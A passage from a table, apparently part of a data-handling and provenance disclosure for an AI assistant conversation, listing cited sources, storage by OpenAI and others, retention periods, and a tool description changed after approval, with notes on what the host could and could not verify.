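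| Sources cited in the report | Issue 412, the recovery plan and the second article | Chosen by the model. The host checked that they support the sentences, but not whether they influenced them |
| Stored by OpenAI | This conversation, until the manager deletes it. No new memories. Administrators' log until 3 January 2027 | Recorded by the host |
| Stored elsewhere | The employer may have exported the log. The search service gives no period for keeping queries | Not known to the host |
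| Changes since approval | Search service approved on 14 September. Description of one tool rewritten on 2 December, with a new field for the customer's name | The host's comparison of the two versions, which can't detect changes to the service's own program |
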